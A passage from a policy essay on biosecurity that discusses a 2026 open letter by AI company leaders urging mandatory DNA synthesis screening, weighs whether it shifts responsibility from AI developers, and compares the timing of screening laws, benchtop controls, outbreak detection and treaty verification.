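On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking American legislators to make synthesis screening mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) contains the letter's text and a list of signatories, which also includes Meta's chief AI officer, executives of several DNA suppliers and many biosecurity specialists.

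The letter asks for a law requiring suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to check both sequences and customers. Suppliers would also have to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that had passed the checks. The letter calls the evidence on how AI affects present biosecurity threats "genuinely mixed", but warns that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from getting biological weapons. The signatories wanted Congress to act that session and asked nothing of AI developers.

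The letter can be read as support for layered defence. The companies already have their own safeguards, and they want another barrier for people who get past them. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published a year earlier by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, covers both technical safeguards and wider measures by society. Two of the signatories are hard to see as spokesmen for the AI industry: Kevin Esvelt, whose team had tested DNA suppliers with real orders, and Sayash Kapoor, who had criticised weak evidence about the risks of open models.

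A more suspicious reading is that the companies are passing the duty to another industry. They use the progress of their own products to explain why the law is urgent, then ask that industry to bear the burden. A law on DNA orders would hardly constrain an AI developer, and if an attack happened anyway, the developer could blame the DNA supplier. A proposal can address both industries. The Belfer Center, for example, wants both universal screening of DNA orders and licensed auditors to enforce AI safeguards.

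Layered defence better explains the letter itself. A letter about a problem that one bill could address needn't list every other duty, and several of the suppliers who would bear the cost signed it. People who favour open models also have a good reason to support it, because screening still works after a developer has released a model's weights. One signatory works at EleutherAI, which publishes open-weight models and helped carry out the filtering experiments.

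The companies' later conduct will be better evidence than the letter of whether they are shifting their duty. If Congress passes a screening law, q will fall and each AI safeguard will prevent somewhat less harm, so a company could honestly argue for refusing fewer borderline questions. But it would be shifting its duty if it relaxed its safeguards as soon as the law passed, before anyone had tested whether suppliers were obeying it.

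### Do AI safeguards reduce the pressure for repairs?

Strong AI safeguards could make governments complacent. A minister who hears that chatbots refuse dangerous questions may decide that a screening law can wait, or that treaty inspections aren't worth a dispute with Russia. The safeguards might then leave the world less safe once open models matched the safeguarded ones.

Recent history gives only indirect evidence on whether AI safeguards make governments neglect other defences. Governments didn't negotiate on verification of the Biological Weapons Convention for two decades after 2001, when there were no AI safeguards to reassure them. The United States moved faster on screening after AI companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025, with two bills in Congress, the June letter and the November policy all following in 2026.

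That sequence is only weak evidence against a strong version of the worry. Fear of AI probably drove both the safeguards and the new rules, so the dates don't show whether governments would have done more if the companies had done less. Better evidence would be a case in which officials delayed fixing a weak control because they trusted AI safeguards. It is equally possible that a successful screening law would reduce the pressure on AI developers.

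### Which repairs could arrive in time?

Some of the possible repairs would take much longer than others. The dates in the table are estimates based on existing schedules and past experience, and most assume that nothing goes wrong.

| Repair | What it would change | When it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Screening law for the whole US market | Fewer dangerous orders filled, whoever pays | Early 2028, if Congress acts early in 2027 and the rules take a year |
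| Controls on benchtop DNA machines | Fewer ways round the suppliers | From October 2027 for new machines under the US policy, and years later for old ones |
| Better detection of outbreaks | A smaller outbreak when the response begins | Gradually, as governments add monitoring sites |
| Medical preparedness | Fewer deaths after an attack | Soon for stockpiled equipment, and months after an outbreak begins for a new vaccine |
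| Verification of the Biological Weapons Convention | Higher risk of exposure for state programmes | Probably the mid-2030s at the earliest |

Treaty verification is the slowest option. If new talks began in 2028, after the next review conference, and took as long as the failed negotiation of 1995 to 2001, governments would not have a text to ratify until 2034. Inspections may be well worth having to restrain states, but they would come too late for a risk that may reach open-weight models within months.

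A screening law would close a large gap soonest, because the suppliers, the software and much of the political support already exist. But it wouldn't close the gap permanently. Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, describe sequence screening as essential but no longer sufficient on its own, and *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* says better screening will probably need AI tools too.

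With benchtop machines, the slow part is replacing those already in laboratories. Governments could speed this up by paying for trade-ins.

Detection and medical preparedness reduce L, the loss from each success, rather than q. If an outbreak doubles every week, discovering it three weeks earlier means health officials begin with an eighth as many cases. Medical preparedness reduces losses later in the outbreak. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the first widely tested vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Shortening that wait in a future pandemic could save many lives.

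These repairs would also help against an attack by a state, an accident or a natural epidemic, even if no DNA order or chatbot was involved. They are therefore easier to justify to someone who doubts that AI adds much risk. But they are expensive and start to work only after people have fallen ill.

To counter the threat from small groups, additional money and political effort should go to screening before treaty verification, with steady spending on detection and medicine in case screening fails. Meanwhile, AI developers can keep strict biology safeguards on their newest models and review them in October 2027, once NIST has had a chance to find out how many suppliers stop dangerous orders.
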